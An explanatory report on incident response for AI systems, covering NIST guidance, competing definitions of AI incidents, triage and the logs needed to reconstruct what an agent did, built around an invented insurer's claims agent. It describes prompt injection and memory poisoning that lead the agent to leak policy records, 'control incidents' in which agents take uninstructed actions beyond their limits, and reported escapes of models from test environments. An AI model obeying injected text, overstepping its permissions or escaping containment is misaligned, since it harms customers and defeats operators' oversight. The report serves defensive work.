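# Incident Response for AI Systems: Classifying Incidents, Judging Automated Defences and Assigning Responsibility

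## What is incident response, and what changes when the system is an AI?

Incident response is the organised work of preparing for, detecting, containing, recovering from and learning from security incidents, such as criminals encrypting a hospital's patient files for ransom or somebody logging in to a bank's systems with a stolen password. Most response plans assume that a human attacker is targeting conventional software. AI systems fit that assumption badly because they can cause harm without any fault in their code, and a single email can be enough to redirect one. The defence may also be software that acts before anyone has reviewed the incident.

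### Events, alerts and incidents

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Special Publication 800-61, the incident response guide published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. It uses a 2014 US statute's definition of an incident as an occurrence that harms, or is about to harm, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority. An actual or imminent breach of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules also counts. An occurrence can therefore be an incident before it has done any harm,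 and a policy breach can be one even if there is no attacker.

A large organisation's computers produce far more events than anyone could read, so detection software monitors them and raises an alert when one matches a known attack or departs from the usual pattern. The alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or hired team that reviews them and carries out the first response. An analyst there looks at what happened around the alert and decides whether it is an incident or a false positive, a harmless event flagged as malicious. If it is an incident, the analyst turns to a playbook, a written procedure for one type of incident. A ransomware playbook might list which machines to disconnect, what to preserve and whom to call.

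In a serious case, one person, the incident commander, has authority over the response while the incident is open. Microsoft's security staff note that the commander need not be the deepest technical expert, since the job is to draw together what the specialists know and decide. Other people have a say too. Nelson and colleagues mention senior leaders, who may reserve decisions such as shutting down a critical service, and asset owners, who know which systems the business needs back first. Outside contractors may act on the organisation's behalf, within limits that a contract should spell out.

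### SP 800-61 and its revisions

NIST published the first edition of SP 800-61 in 2004 to help organisations build an incident response function, which was new to them, according to Nelson (2026) in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. Revision 2 followed in August 2012 and described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. This suited the time because, according to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were relatively rare and teams usually finished with one in a day or two, so a separate group could handle it and write up the lessons afterwards. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait for those lessons.

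Revision 3, published on 3 April 2025, replaces the circle with the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policy and decides who has authority. Under Identify, it works out what it owns and what threatens it, and under Protect, it puts safeguards in place. These three continue whether or not there is an incident. Incident response itself consists of Detect, Respond and Recover, in which the organisation finds and analyses possible attacks, acts on them, and restores what they damaged. The organisation feeds lessons from any of the six Functions into a category named Improvement as soon as it learns them.

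The new edition also no longer includes detailed guidance on how to respond to incidents. Nelson and colleagues explain that these details change too often, and differ too much between technologies, for a single static publication to cover. A reader who wants to know how to isolate a compromised server or chatbot must look elsewhere. The edition mentions AI as one of several kinds of risk, along with privacy, safety and reputation, that should inform decisions during an incident. The six Functions name no technology, so they have the advantage of applying to an AI system without amendment, but the organisation has to work out for itself what each of them means in practice.

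### What an AI system consists of

The model is only one part of an AI system. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools.

Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant, an agent that reads claimants' emails, retrieves policy records and sends replies. When an email arrives, ordinary software assembles a text for the model. This text starts with the system prompt, which contains the insurer's standing instructions, followed by the email, the policy record retrieved from a database and any saved notes from earlier exchanges. The model processes the text and produces more, which may include a draft reply, a request to use a tool, or both. A tool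 request has a fixed format and might be to look up a second record or send the message. The surrounding software carries out the request using the agent's credentials, which give access to the mailbox and the policy database.

Each part gives an attacker a way in. The model receives all its input as one run of text and cannot reliably distinguish the insurer's instructions from a sentence in a claimant's email. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in the input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Memory can make the effect last, because a planted note may shape replies long after the original email has gone. The possible harm depends largely on the tools. An agent with a mailbox, for example, can send a harmful sentence to ten thousand people, which a model without tools cannot do.

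Responders therefore need to know what kind of system they are dealing with. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes five designs: a plain language model, a model with memory, a model with retrieval, an agent, and an agent with retrieval. It gives attack techniques and mitigations for each. The invented claims assistant is an agent with retrieval and also has memory, so its owners would have to read the guidance for several designs.

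### AI as target, source of harm and tool

An AI system can be the target of an incident, for example when someone steals a model, corrupts its training data or injects instructions into its input. It can also cause harm with no attacker present, such as when a model invents a fact in a setting where people rely on it. Raunak and Cihon (2026) draw a similar contrast in *AI Incident Management*, where AI is the object of an incident when an adversary compromises it and the subject when its use or failure does the damage.

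Attackers also use AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes a February 2026 attack in which a low-skilled person used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices whose owners had weak passwords and no second login check. In a June 2026 case, attackers used multiple AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. Defenders use the same technology to analyse network traffic and search source code for vulnerabilities. Some of their software also takes automated defensive actions, such as blocking a request or disabling an account without prior human approval.

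Nelson treats these roles as specific to the event. This is sensible because AI systems can play several of them in one night. For example, an attacker's AI may write the email that injects instructions into a company's agent, and a defender's AI may then suspend that agent.

Some of these roles require more changes to an existing plan than others. If only the attacker uses AI, much of the plan still works. A phishing email written by a machine calls for roughly the same response as one written by a person, though there may be many more of them. Nelson asked in May 2026 which actual incidents would justify new guidance. The case for change is stronger when the organisation's own system is the target or the source of harm, or when its own defence acted automatically. On automated defence, Nelson observes that revision 3 does not assume defenders have adopted AI.

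### What fails in older plans, and what holds

In conventional software, the same input produces the same bad output, so investigators can replay an incident, trace the defect, correct it and run the input again to prove that the correction works. Microsoft argues that this approach fails with AI, because a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. An injection that fails when rerun may therefore still have succeeded the first time. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) conclude that investigators must reconstruct events from records of the interaction, since rerunning the attack reveals little about what happened.

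An AI incident may have no single flaw that somebody can patch. Harmful behaviour can come from a combination of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's words and retrieved documents, and an investigation may narrow these down without isolating one cause. The remedies are also less precise than a patch. A team may rewrite the system prompt, restrict what the agent can access, train the model further or move to a newer version. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that any of these changes can alter seemingly unrelated behaviour, and they want a standing set of tests rerun after each one.

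This argument has limits, because much of an AI system is conventional software that conventional fixes work on. Suppose the invented insurer's assistant could open every policy record but needed only the claimant's. An engineer can correct that permission, and the correction will hold whatever text the model produces. But there is no equivalent patch for the model's tendency to follow instructions that turn up in its input.

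The third difficulty is evidence. Security teams are used to records of network traffic, logins, file changes and running programs. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that when an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network records show just another successful request. There may be no malware or stolen password to find. The useful traces are in the prompts, outputs and tool calls, and an organisation may have few of these, partly because AI systems often keep minimal logs to protect privacy. Microsoft adds that defenders without these traces may first learn of an incident from social media or customer complaints. By then, a faulty filter could have let through thousands of harmful outputs.

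These are practitioners' accounts. Microsoft sells security products, Meghnagi and colleagues are consultants at Deloitte Italy, and neither source reports how often older plans have failed. The mechanisms they describe are not in much doubt, though, and anyone can check the first by asking a chatbot the same question twice.

Microsoft holds that most of the fundamentals of incident response still apply to AI systems, beginning with the principle that somebody must be in charge and everyone must know who it is. The Coalition for Secure AI keeps that principle and makes the incident commander accountable both for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. It also keeps NIST's six Functions but updates their contents. For example, the inventory under Identify now has to include datasets, models and prompts.

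Containment, which means stopping an incident from causing further harm before its cause is fully known, also carries over to AI systems. Microsoft suggests disabling a feature, applying a content filter or throttling access while the investigation continues. This approach rests on the assumption that a needless stop does less damage than letting the harm continue. That is usually true for one employee's laptop, but less clearly so for an assistant that handles all of a company's correspondence with its customers. Meghnagi and colleagues concede that shutting down such a system may be the safest choice but still an expensive one.

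### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's main attempt to fit AI into its security framework is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596). Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) issued it as a preliminary draft in December. The Profile goes through the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework and sets priorities for AI in three focus areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems themselves, Defend covers using AI in an organisation's own defence and the difficulties that come with it, and Thwart covers resilience against attacks that use AI.

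None of the three focus areas is devoted to harm that an AI system causes without an adversary's involvement, although this is one of the roles AI can play in an incident. The gap is understandable in a cybersecurity document, and Raunak and Cihon proposed separate work at NIST on misuse and malfunction.

The Profile remains unfinished. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that it drew more than 1,400 comments. In May 2026, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the next version "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no later draft.

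NIST has not yet updated SP 800-61 for AI either. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, but its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still lists the update as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "AI".) The newest official guidance is a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. For now, a business that only runs an agent has to combine these practices with a general guide and an unfinished profile.

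### 02:14 at the insurer

The invented insurer is such a business. It is a deployer, meaning that it uses an outside provider's model in its own business. Its claims assistant runs through the night, when few staff are on duty.

At 02:14 a security tool flags unusual outbound email from the assistant's account and suspends the assistant's credentials without waiting for approval. The assistant can no longer open the mailbox, retrieve a policy record or send a reply, so claims processing stops. An alert appears in the SOC.

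The analyst on duty can see that the email was unusual and that the tool acted, but nobody yet knows whether there was an attack. A claimant's message may have contained injected instructions, and the assistant may have been sending policy records to a stranger. Or a storm may have led to a surge in genuine claims, which the assistant was answering as it should.

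## Which events count as AI incidents, and how should they be classified?

At 02:20, six minutes after the suspension, the analyst at the invented insurer opens an incident record and has to choose a category. The category determines which playbook the analyst follows and whom the SOC wakes. But no definition of an AI incident is generally accepted, and the main candidates differ on fairly ordinary cases.

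### Attack, malfunction and harm

The narrowest definition comes from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA-led partnership of agencies and companies. As Raunak and Cihon quote it, an AI cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or has created, or of the information on any of them. This closely follows NIST's general definition of a security incident but leaves out the second half, which counts breaches of law, security policy and acceptable-use rules. For example, an employee who runs a private business through the company's chatbot may break acceptable-use rules without endangering any data, which would be an incident under NIST's general definition but not under the JCDC's.

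In May 2026, NIST used the JCDC wording as the working definition of "AI under attack", the first of two proposed categories. Raunak and Cihon's examples include prompt injection, model theft and membership inference, in which an attacker works out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data. The second category, AI-induced incidents, covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system where nobody has compromised its security. It includes cases that have little else in common for a responder, such as a state running hacking operations through many accounts with an AI provider (deliberate misuse) and a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions (a malfunction).

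The boundary between the two categories is sometimes unclear. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack, but they count it as misuse when somebody uses a model's outputs to train an uncensored version of it. The model's provider might well call that theft. They also suggest limiting the category of AI-induced harms, for instance to national security and public safety, which would exclude most of what could go wrong at an insurer. NIST kept the two-way division in its November bulletin, but added "unintended actions" to misuse and malfunction.

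In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, has published a much broader definition. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event that results from undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system and directly or indirectly causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. This covers both intentional incidents, such as data poisoning and backdoors, and unintentional ones, such as discrimination, user error and decisions that the system had no authority to make. Read literally, however, the definition leaves out the theft of a model's files from a server, because copying the files causes no odd behaviour in the model.

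The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which a system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate. This definition is useful because it makes clear that somebody must set a threshold. However, two insurers with different tolerances could disagree about whether the same error is an incident.

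### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices that add a category for agents that exceed their limits without being told to. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

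In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or maintain human oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit. The actions may occur during development, testing or everyday use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or some information is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server without being directed to. But a control incident need not involve computer security. An agent might also move machinery, contact outsiders or make financial transactions without authority.

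Here, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A prompt injection therefore counts as instructed, even though the insurer never wanted its assistant to obey a stranger, because the definition depends on where the action originated and not on whether the operator approved of it. The agencies treat a backdoored model, one built to misbehave on a hidden trigger, in the same way.

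The distinction matters because the two kinds of incident need different repairs. After an injection, responders can look for the attacker's text and close the channel it came through. After a control incident there is no such text, so they have to examine the agent's task, permissions and training. Some cases may be mixed, since the agencies say only that they do not treat an injection as the *primary* cause of a control incident. Suppose an injected email asks the invented assistant for a policy record, and the assistant finds the record locked and, without being told to, searches an employee's mailbox for a copy.

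A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the assistant drafted a message to somebody it had no permission to contact, and an unrelated spam filter stopped it, that would be a near-miss, and the insurer would have reason to check its controls. Some near-misses qualify as incidents under NIST's general definition, which covers imminent as well as actual harm.

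The agencies had in mind highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little supervision. The insurer's assistant answers one email at a time, so it is at the edge of that group or outside it. The insurer can still use the definitions, but must decide for itself what "significant" means.

The table below applies the definitions to four invented events at the insurer.

| Event | AI under attack (JCDC wording) | AI-induced incident | Brennen's AI incident | Control incident |
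|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant send a policy record to a stranger | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The assistant invents an exclusion and tells a claimant that a valid claim has failed | No | Yes, unless only public-safety harms count | Yes | No |
| With no attacker involved, the assistant writes to a claimant's employer, which its instructions forbid | Only if the message puts data at risk | Yes, if harm results and falls within scope | Yes, if harm is possible | Yes, if significant |
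| A thief copies the assistant's saved notes from a server | Yes | No | No, on a literal reading | No |

No single column covers all four events. NIST's two categories together come closest, if the second is not limited to national security and public safety. An organisation could reasonably use both to set the scope of its plan. It would then record control incidents as a separate type within the second category, because a hallucination and an agent that ignores its limits require different investigations.

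### How many incidents involve an attacker?

A 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI covered 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021. Brennen reports that 95% of them were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. A response plan that starts only when someone detects an attack would not have helped in those cases.

However, the percentage depends partly on the definition of an AI incident. In-Q-Tel includes discrimination and opaque decisions, which few security teams would have expected to handle. Under the JCDC wording, most of the 160 would probably not have counted, and the share involving an attacker would have been much higher.

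Press reports are also a limited sample. Journalists hear about visible harm, such as an accident or an unfair refusal. An attacker who extracts training data through repeated questioning may leave no visible victim, and a company that notices has little reason to announce it, so attacks are likely to be under-represented. The sample also ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and so before companies began giving language models access to mailboxes and databases, which made it possible to redirect a model by sending it an email.

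More recent evidence does not suggest that incidents without attackers have become rare. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at the AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments might have occurred in the summer of 2026. This is a guess about testing, which has little bearing on insurers, but the wide range shows how poorly incidents are still counted. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a mandatory federal repository of first-hand, validated reports that officials could investigate, with an anonymous channel for engineers who fear reprisals. Aviation already collects reports systematically and offers de-identified reporting.

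A company cannot use the 95% figure to predict what share of its own incidents will involve an attacker, but the figure does show that incidents without one have been common enough to need a plan. At a minimum, the insurer's plan should let the SOC open a case for a harmful output and should name somebody to take over the case if no attacker is found.

### Two lists in one framework

Once an organisation has decided what counts, it needs categories for sorting the cases. The Coalition for Secure AI divides AI security incidents into five domains, which it bases on "the attack vector and impact area":

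- Data incidents include poisoning, for example when somebody adds fake reviews to a dataset so that a model favours certain products.
- Model incidents include theft, such as reverse engineering a company's chatbot to replicate its behaviour.
- Deployment incidents include indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where an assistant will read it and so gets the assistant to disclose restricted information.
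- Infrastructure incidents include abuse of a service, for example when somebody floods an AI translation service with requests until it stops working properly.
- User interaction incidents include criminals' use of AI to write convincing phishing emails.

Sorting by both the route of attack and the area of impact can place one event in two domains. If a planted instruction leads the insurer's assistant to reveal policy records, the route belongs under deployment, but the result looks like data leakage, which the Coalition lists under data. The deployment domain also includes "rogue" agents that take unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when the user says thanks. It therefore combines instructed and uninstructed behaviour, which the October practices separate.

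The framework's executive summary uses a different list, with four parts: performance and robustness failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias incidents, and misuse and abuse. Suppose the wording of an email bypasses the insurer's safeguards and makes the assistant misbehave. The executive summary classifies crafted inputs that bypass filters or controls as a performance and robustness failure, but the main text classifies manipulating a model's input to bypass safeguards as prompt injection, which is a deployment incident. A manager who has read only the summary might send the case to the team responsible for accuracy, while an analyst working from the main text would treat it as an attack.

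Responders are meant to use the five domains under the framework's triage instructions, so those should take precedence during an incident. But the insurer would do better to choose one list in advance and write down a rule for cases that fit more than one category. One workable rule is to file each case by the harm it caused and record the route separately.

### New categories or extra fields?

Megas and colleagues argue in their draft Profile that AI brings new attack methods, so organisations need to create new incident categories that "capture this added dimension". They also recommend categorising AI-related reports differently from other reports. Such labels help get incidents to the right people. If the SOC files a leak simply as a data breach, it may go to staff who have never examined a prompt, whereas an AI category could bring in the model owner at once.

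The main counterargument is that common categories let organisations compare incidents. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a form, revised by CISA in November 2026, that organisations use to report whether they faced malware, deception, hacking or an insider threat. The form also uses terms from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques from the research organisation MITRE. Consistent terms help CISA see when attacks on different organisations may belong to one campaign. If the invented insurer reported an "AI incident" and a bank reported the same attacker's work as "deception", the connection would be harder to spot.

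Another objection is that, as the AI Safety Institute points out, an AI incident may not be recognisable as one when it occurs. Ordinary security monitoring often detects it as a cybersecurity incident, and only later analysis suggests that AI was involved. An analyst who has to choose between an AI category and a conventional one at the start may have to guess, but could enter "unknown" if AI involvement were recorded in a separate field.

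For most incidents, then, extra fields look like the better choice. The insurer would keep its usual categories, such as data breach and service outage, and add fields for whether an AI system was involved, in what role, and which component failed. Another field could record the attack technique, using ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Entering "yes" or "suspected" in the first field would automatically alert the model owner, which keeps the main benefit of a separate category. This arguably satisfies the draft Profile too, since a field is one way to capture an added dimension.

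New categories still make sense for events with no counterpart in the old list. Invented policy exclusions and control incidents, for example, are not malware, deception, hacking or insider threats, although some organisations will be tempted to classify a disobedient AI agent as an insider.

### Five triage questions

Triage is the quick sorting of cases by urgency and type. It cannot wait for a full explanation, because AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, according to Brennen. The Coalition for Secure AI asks responders to confirm whether there is a security incident, classify it, identify the affected components, estimate its effects and assign a priority. The five questions below cover most of these steps, and an analyst can answer them in a few minutes.

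1. What was harmed, or is about to be? The answer may be people, data, money or a service. If nobody can point to actual or imminent harm, or to a breach of policy, the occurrence remains an event.
2. Was there an adversary? The possible answers are yes, no and unknown. A lack of malware or stolen passwords does not justify a "no", since an injection may consist only of text.
3. Which component failed? It may be the model, its instructions, a data source, the memory, a tool or the surrounding software. This question often takes longest to answer. Turri notes that faults can enter at many points in a system's life, including data updates, retraining and even the response to an earlier incident.
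4. Is the harm continuing? Suspending an agent stops its actions but may leave other effects in place, such as a false statement that a claimant is relying on.
5. Can the harm be reversed? Staff can restore an altered policy record from a backup, but they cannot make a stranger forget a claimant's medical history.

The questions are numbered in an order that suits the written record. In a live case, the analyst should start with the fourth question, because stopping ongoing harm is more urgent than classifying it.

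Organisations then use the answers to give the incident a severity rating, which determines how many people respond and how quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set criteria and severity scores in advance for control incidents and near-misses. They name two factors, the actions the agent took and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, but leave the scores to future work. The Coalition's factors include the number of systems and people affected (the "blast radius"), regulatory exposure and the impact on customers. Neither document provides a finished scale, so each organisation has to write its own.

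The invented insurer might use three severity levels. A case is high severity if serious harm is continuing, or if it has reached people outside the company and staff cannot undo it. It is medium if the harm has stopped but repairing it will take staff substantial work, and low if the effects are small and easy to reverse. An attacker's involvement does not by itself raise the rating, because claimants whose records leak suffer much the same harm from an attack as from a bug. It does affect the answer to the fourth question, since an attacker may try again.

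When the cause is unknown, the insurer rates the case by the worst explanation still consistent with the evidence. But if every odd night at the claims desk counts as high severity, tired staff will start to ignore the rating. The analyst should therefore record a time to review each provisional rating, perhaps an hour later, and lower it as soon as the evidence allows.

Software may propose the category and rating before the analyst sees the case. Megas and colleagues want organisations to use AI analytics to flag attacks such as data poisoning in real time, but to review the results and escalate misclassified incidents to human analysts. The record should therefore show whether a person or a program made each entry.

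### The record at 02:20

Suspending the assistant harms the insurer's business, but under the JCDC wording the outage is not itself a cybersecurity incident, because the insurer's own tool caused it and had the authority to do so. The unusual email that came before the outage might be one.

The worst explanation the analyst has not ruled out is that a stranger has received policy records. Nobody could reverse that, and it would affect people outside the company, so the analyst rates the case high. The first column of entries below shows the record at 02:20, and the other two show how it would change under the two explanations the analyst is considering.

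| Field | At 02:20 | If staff find an injected email and leaked records | If the emails were replies to genuine storm claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Suspected incident | Confirmed incident | False positive |
| Category | Possible data breach | Data breach | Service outage |
| AI system's role | Unknown | Target of an attack | None in causing the harm |
| Harm | Claims stopped; disclosure possible | Claims stopped; policy records disclosed | Claims stopped |
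| Adversary | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Failed component | Unknown | Model obeyed text in an email; access to records possibly too broad | None in the assistant; the security tool misread a surge |
| Continuing? | Email stopped; outage continues | Outage continues; planted notes may remain in memory | Outage continues until restart |
| Reversible? | Outage yes; disclosure no | Disclosure no | Largely, by clearing the backlog |
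| Severity | High | High | Low, if the delay is short |

A less likely explanation is that the assistant had begun writing to people it had no permission to contact, without any injected text or storm. The insurer would then enter "no" for the adversary, record the assistant as the source of harm and, if the breach was significant, classify the case as a control incident. If the suspension came before any such message was sent, the case might be a near-miss instead.

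Whatever staff find, they should add the new classification beneath the old one, with the time, their name and the evidence, and leave the 02:20 entry unchanged. An update might read: "07:45, model owner. Adversary changed from unknown to yes. Hidden instruction found in a claimant's email." A reviewer can then see what the analyst knew during the night and will not mistake a reasonable early judgement for an error. The person making the update needs to have seen the email and a record of what the assistant did after reading it, so the insurer needs to keep both.

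## What records are needed to reconstruct what an AI system did?

Ordinary security records cannot show whether one of the hypothetical insurer's emails was a leak, so an investigator needs the assistant's prompts, outputs and tool calls. The system can record these only while it is running. Saul (2025), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that investigators will have no evidence that wasn't collected before the incident.

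### Which record answers which question

The table lists the records an investigator needs to reconstruct a run, which is everything the assistant does in response to one email. Most are among the log fields that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. Others come from *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts' views about reporting attacks on agents.

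| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | What text did the model have in front of it? |
| Raw output | What did the model write, before any filter or person changed it? |
| System prompt, with its version | What standing instructions applied at the time? |
| Model version and settings | Which model ran, and had somebody just changed it? |
| Retrieved documents, with their sources | Which files or records reached the model, and where did they come from? |
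| Memory reads and writes | Did an earlier conversation influence this run, and could this run influence later ones? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the assistant do, to which record, and did it work? |
| Identity and permission for each call | Under whose authority did the assistant act, and why did the software allow it? |
| Trace identifier | Which of these entries belong to the same run? |

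The level of detail in a record matters as much as its type. A log entry such as "policy lookup, successful" does not help in investigating a leak, because the assistant makes hundreds of lookups a night. The investigator needs the lookup's argument, here the policy number, and the record it returned.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the records left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. They installed it and copied its disk before and after each test action to see which files had changed. The session transcript was the richest source, containing the user's messages and each tool call with its arguments and result. But OpenClaw did not keep the full text it assembled for the model at each step, and it deleted runtime logs after 24 hours. Gruber and Hilgert could recover some earlier versions of its memory files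 from edits recorded in the transcript, but not changes a person made outside the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend storing the full prompt in a form nobody can alter. They also recommend recording a version number for each data source, or keeping a complete copy if the agent can write to it.

Records of retrieved documents need to be equally exact. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an investigation of GPT-Researcher, an application that had produced a report with false information. Using the application's log, the analyst could rule out that the model had made the information up or taken it from tampered web pages. The remaining explanation was a poisoned file in the knowledge base, but the log did not show which file, or which function call had loaded it. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought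 in outside content, and the log helped eliminate only 377 of them. Checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would have taken hours. A log line with the file's name, written just before the program loaded it, would have identified the file to remove.

Cai and colleagues built a tool that narrowed the search to one correct call in each of eight attack incidents. The tool works on applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents in which the model chooses the next step, so an insurer whose assistant chooses its own tools would have to rely on good logging.

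A vendor's standard trace may not be enough to reconstruct a decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, took one worked example from each of six common trace formats and checked which facts about a decision an investigator could recover. Completeness scores ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%. One example per format is too few to rank vendors, but these scores are a good reason to test a trace before relying on it. The model's reasoning was the only gap that did not depend on the format.

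Some models write out their reasoning before they act. Gruber and Hilgert found that the provider decides how much of this reasoning the customer sees, and that several providers return only a summary. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record. An investigator can use the reasoning for leads but should base findings on inputs, outputs and tool calls.

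### Why a rerun may not reproduce the behaviour

Gruber and Hilgert fixed every setting they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. When asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of periodic tasks.

Rerunning an AI system may not reproduce what it did the first time, for three reasons. A model usually picks each piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations, so the same prompt can lead to different answers and tool calls. The prompt may also have changed, because the software builds it from memory and files that change over time. Outside services may also return something different the second time.

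Where providers allowed it, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, turned the randomness setting ("temperature") down to zero and fixed the seed, the number that starts the random choices. They caution that this does not guarantee identical results from a model on a provider's servers.

The simplest solution is to keep the raw output, as the Coalition for Secure AI advises, so that nobody has to regenerate it. Reruns can then answer other questions, such as how often the same input would cause the same harm. For a fair test, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls for the complete inputs and the same model version, settings and runtime environment. The insurer should use an isolated copy with made-up customers, because the rerun may otherwise leak the record again.

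Suppose the insurer reruns a suspicious email 50 times and the assistant discloses a record in six of those runs. The insurer should report "6 of 50", or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 24%. If the true rate is 12%, a single rerun has an 88% chance of showing nothing wrong, and ten reruns have about a 28% chance, so one clean rerun is weak evidence that the email is harmless.

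The insurer should also run the email 50 times with the suspicious text removed. If the disclosures stop, that text is the likely cause. Too few trials can be inconclusive. Yun and colleagues reran an incident in a simulated bank twice with the suspect input and twice without it. The incident did not recur in either case, so they could not tell whether the input had mattered.

The 12% figure measures only the risk of another disclosure. Investigators need the saved output and the mail server's records to determine whether the original disclosure happened.

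### Tracing an action to a person, an agent or an attacker

A non-human identity is an account or credential that software uses to act. The invented assistant might have a service account for the mailbox and an API key (a long secret string) for the provider's model. It might also have a delegated token, which lets it act on behalf of a particular employee within set limits. Saul finds that such identities are often missing from the inventories that responders use, and recommends giving each one a human owner who understands its technical role and business purpose.

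An investigator can start with the system the action affected. The policy database's log shows which credential opened the record, and the inventory links that credential to the assistant and its owner. The investigator can then use the trace identifier to find the run, and then the email that started it.

The next step is to compare the database's log with the assistant's own. If the lookup appears in both, the assistant probably made it, and the saved prompt will show any injected instruction to make it. If it appears only in the database's log, somebody may have stolen the credential and used it directly. A logging fault or a deleted entry would leave the same gap, though, and Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call missing from the transcript as a possible sign of tampering.

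It is harder to reconstruct what the assistant did if it used an employee's token. The database may record that employee's name, even if the employee was not involved. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, argues that each agent should have a unique identity, because shared accounts and borrowed tokens obscure who did what. Pustozerova and colleagues want the record of each tool call to show whether the agent used its own identity or a user's. Megas and colleagues suggest logging AI traffic separately from other network traffic, so that responders can easily tell whether a person or an AI system started an event.

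These measures work best when one agent acts alone. If it passes a task to a second agent, which calls a service with another token, the investigator has to trace how authority was passed on at each step. Pustozerova and colleagues regard this as an open research problem, partly because tokens are secrets that an organisation cannot simply copy into a report.

Goli also wants separate policy software, not the model, to record why each action was allowed. The record should include the decision, the policy version and any human approval. At the insurer, an entry might read "allowed: this account may open all insurance policies", so an engineer would know which permission to narrow.

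### Privacy, retention and the provider's records

The most useful records are also the most sensitive. Claimants write about their injuries, addresses and bank accounts, and a full prompt log is a second copy of those details that a thief could steal.

Some organisations may prefer to store only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The insurer could use it to confirm that a file it still has is the one the model read, but could not recover a hidden instruction from a file that nobody kept. Redaction can also remove the policy number an investigator needs. A better compromise is to keep complete logs in a restricted store for a limited time and give staff redacted copies for everyday use. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, which would be extended if an investigation begins and set longer from the start where incidents would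 be more likely or more severe.

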